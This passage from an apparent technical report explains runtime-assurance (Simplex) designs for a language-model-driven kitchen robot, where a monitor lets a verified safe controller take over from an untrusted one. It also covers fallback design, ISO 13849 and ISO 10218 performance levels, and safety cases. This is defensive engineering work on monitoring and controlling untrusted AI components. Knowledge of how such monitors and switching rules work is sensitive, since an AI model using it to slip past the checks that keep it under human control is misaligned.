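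According to *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), the main difficulty is designing the switching rule. The safe controller has to take over early enough to prevent a crash, but no earlier than necessary, because the other controller performs better. Suppose the cart from the earlier examples moves towards a wall at 1 m/s, can accelerate or brake at 2 m/s², and the monitor acts every 0.1 seconds. If the monitor has to allow for any command, the cart could speed up to 1.2 m/s during the next step. It would travel 11 cm in that step and then need 36 cm to stop, so the safe controller has to take over 47 cm from the wall. If the monitor can read the next command and the command is to coast, the safe controller can wait until the cart is 35 cm from the wall.

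The classic design also requires engineers to prove in advance that the safe controller is safe, which is hard for MPC. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace that proof. In one of its case studies, neural networks control groups of F-16 aircraft and sometimes output unsafe commands, but the aircraft provably never collide. The predictive filters described earlier work in the same way, because they act only while they have a checked backup plan.

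In traditional Simplex, the safe controller stays in control permanently after a switch, so a single false alarm would keep the robot from returning to its normal work. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added switching back and retraining of the neural controller. With a language module, switching back needs an extra condition. If a wrong constraint caused the danger and is still in force, the robot will head for the same danger again, so it should resume only with a new problem that has passed the checker.

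An architecture like this is not automatically safe. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for advice that language models give in industry, copies the separation between an untrusted model and an independent evaluator, but states that it does not inherit Simplex's formal guarantees. Those guarantees depend on the safe controller and the switching rule, and they cover only what the monitor can measure.

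### When stopping is not safe

The safe controller usually brakes, and braking can do harm in cases besides the unattended stove. An arm that stops while pressing someone's hand against the table keeps pressing. A two-legged robot that stops mid-step falls over, and one that stops in a doorway may block the way out of a burning building.

Zheng and colleagues list other fallbacks, including a safe hover for drones and operation at restricted speed. These also have limits. For example, a drone with three minutes of battery that needs one minute to land can hover for at most two minutes. Engineers therefore have to include a time limit when they plan a fallback.

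Fallbacks can also conflict. Opening the gripper frees a trapped hand but drops the pan. The revised standard for industrial robots includes a "normal stop", which should not unintentionally release the load, according to *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a standards committee member on the website of IBF Solutions, a consultancy. To free a trapped hand without dropping the pan, however, the arm has to back away a few centimetres with the gripper closed, which requires power and a working controller.

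A sensible rule is to let the robot start a subtask only if a checked fallback exists from every state it may pass through. If turning off the stove takes 20 seconds and the limit is ten minutes, the robot has to begin by 9 minutes 40 seconds. It also needs a clear path to the knob until then, which nobody can guarantee. A timer that cuts off the gas is better because it works even if the robot breaks down.

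### How strong the evidence must be

Machine builders already have targets for dangerous failures. *Machine Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a university compendium, explains the *performance levels* of the standard ISO 13849, which run from a (least reliable) to e (most reliable). A level applies to one *safety function*, such as cutting the power when someone opens a guard, and covers the whole chain from the sensor to the motor. The required level depends on how serious the injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether they could avoid it. In Lundteigen's example, the door switch on a circular saw needs level d.

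The two right-hand columns below are calculations for a robot that receives ten instructions an hour. They use the highest failure rate each level allows and the 3/p rule.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | At most one dangerous error in | Trials without a dangerous error |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 100,000 instructions | 300,000 |
| b | 3 · 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 million | 3 million |
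| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 · 10⁻⁶ | 3.3 million | 10 million |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10 million | 30 million |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 100 million | 300 million |

One robot working day and night at ten instructions an hour would need about 340 years to complete the 30 million trials for level d. A thousand robots would need 125 days, but they would have to repeat the trials for every new language model. Written tests are faster, but someone has to label them. At the speed reported for KnowNo's single-step tasks (400 labels in an hour and a half), 30 million labels would take about 112,000 hours. The labellers would also have to make fewer than one dangerous mistake in ten million, which people can't do.

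At ten instructions an hour, a module that gets 5% of them wrong makes a mistake every two hours on average. Even if only one mistake in a hundred is dangerous, the rate of dangerous mistakes is 5,000 times the highest rate for level d.

Engineers can reduce the number of tests they need by counting how often a situation arises. If the robot handles a hot pan near a child in only one of 1,000 instructions, it can be allowed one dangerous error in 10,000 such cases, and 30,000 tests of that situation are enough. But in a family with small children, the situation may arise far more often.

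The comparison with machine parts is imperfect because the usual calculations assume that failures occur at a constant rate. That is reasonable for many electronic parts, but a sentence that misleads a language model may mislead it every time someone says it. Safety engineers call such faults *systematic*, and the standards require both measures to avoid them and a low failure rate.

### The rules as of October 2026

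A new edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, appeared in February 2025. The old edition required level d for safety-related control functions in general. According to IBF Solutions, the new one lists the safety functions separately and gives each a default level, which designers can change if they do a more thorough risk assessment. The default is level c for the emergency stop and level d for a protective stop and for reduced speed, which may be at most 250 mm/s, half the speed of the gripper in this report's examples. The new edition also creates a class for very weak robots, which usually need only level b.

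On 7 September 2026, the European Union listed the new edition as a harmonised standard under its Machinery Directive. A manufacturer who follows it can presume that the robot meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Machinery Regulation replaces the directive on 20 January 2027 and, according to Lundteigen, adds rules on autonomous machines, collaboration with people, the safe use of AI and cybersecurity. Because the listing is under the old directive, manufacturers should check what legal effect it has under the regulation.

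ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the first part of ISO 10218, does not cover a robot that cooks steak at home, because its scope excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public. The robot's designers can still use the standard's failure-rate targets, but following the standard would not show that the robot is safe in a home.

### Keeping the safety function outside the language module

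Many engineers would argue against trying to show level d for a language model. They would put the safety function in a separate part, so that the language module needs no performance level. The standards encourage this design. Lundteigen notes that ISO 13849 requires builders to show that other functions, even when faulty, cannot block or delay a safety function. Builders often use separate processors to ensure this.

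Another requirement is that only authorised people, not users, can modify safety-related software. If a generated constraint were part of the safety function, every spoken instruction would change that function. A robot like NARRATE could probably meet this requirement only by treating generated constraints as ordinary task software and relying on the fixed constraints for safety.

For collisions, speed and force, the reply is convincing. Engineers can build a protective stop from components with known failure rates and add these rates, as Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure* describes for a related standard. The sum has no term for the language model. For example, if the sensor, the logic and the power switch have two, one and three dangerous failures per ten million hours, the total is six, which is within level d.

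For hazards that depend on meaning, the reply works only if a separate part can recognise the hazard. A thermometer and a simple rule can stop the robot from handing over anything above 50 °C, but no comparable sensor detects peanuts in a sauce or shows that a guest is allergic to them. If the robot depends on a language model to notice the danger, the model is performing the safety function, even if the designers call it something else. Engineers can then forbid the task, ask a person to confirm it or accept a much weaker guarantee. Showing that the model meets even the lowest performance level would take 300,000 trials without a dangerous error.

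### What a safety case would argue

A safety case combines the contracts and the evidence in one document. It divides a main claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence or a stated assumption. ScenicProver generates safety cases automatically as trees, with the claim about the whole system at the top and the individual proofs, tests and assumptions at the bottom.

The claim about the kitchen robot must first specify where and for whom it is safe, for example in a kitchen with a level floor and only adults present. For physical harm, the argument would be that the protective stop meets level d, that the filter's proof applies to this arm, and that the sensors detect every kind of obstacle in the kitchen. The last point needs the most evidence, because neither the proof nor the components' failure rates cover the possibility that the sensors miss a glass door.

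For harm that depends on meaning, the case would list the known hazards and how the robot handles each. A thermometer covers hot objects, a gas timer covers the stove, and a ban covers food for people with allergies. For the remaining hazards, the case would rely on the language module's measured error rate. If the module completes 3,000 relevant tests without a dangerous error, engineers can claim a rate below one in 1,000 for similar instructions. At ten such instructions an hour, this allows up to one dangerous error every 100 hours, which few people would accept if the harm were serious. The case would then have to restrict the robot to tasks where such an error does little damage.

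Zheng and colleagues warn against merging proofs, test results and field reports into a single confidence score, because these kinds of evidence differ in strength and depend on different assumptions. The case should show that the collision claim rests on a proof and component data, while the claim about spilled water rests on 3,000 written tests.

They also argue that engineers have to keep the safety case up to date after the robot goes on sale, since each piece of evidence is valid only while its assumptions hold. If the supplier replaces the language model, the filter's proof is unaffected, but the 3,000 tests were run on a model that the robot no longer uses. Until engineers repeat the tests, the robot should accept only tasks whose safety does not depend on them.
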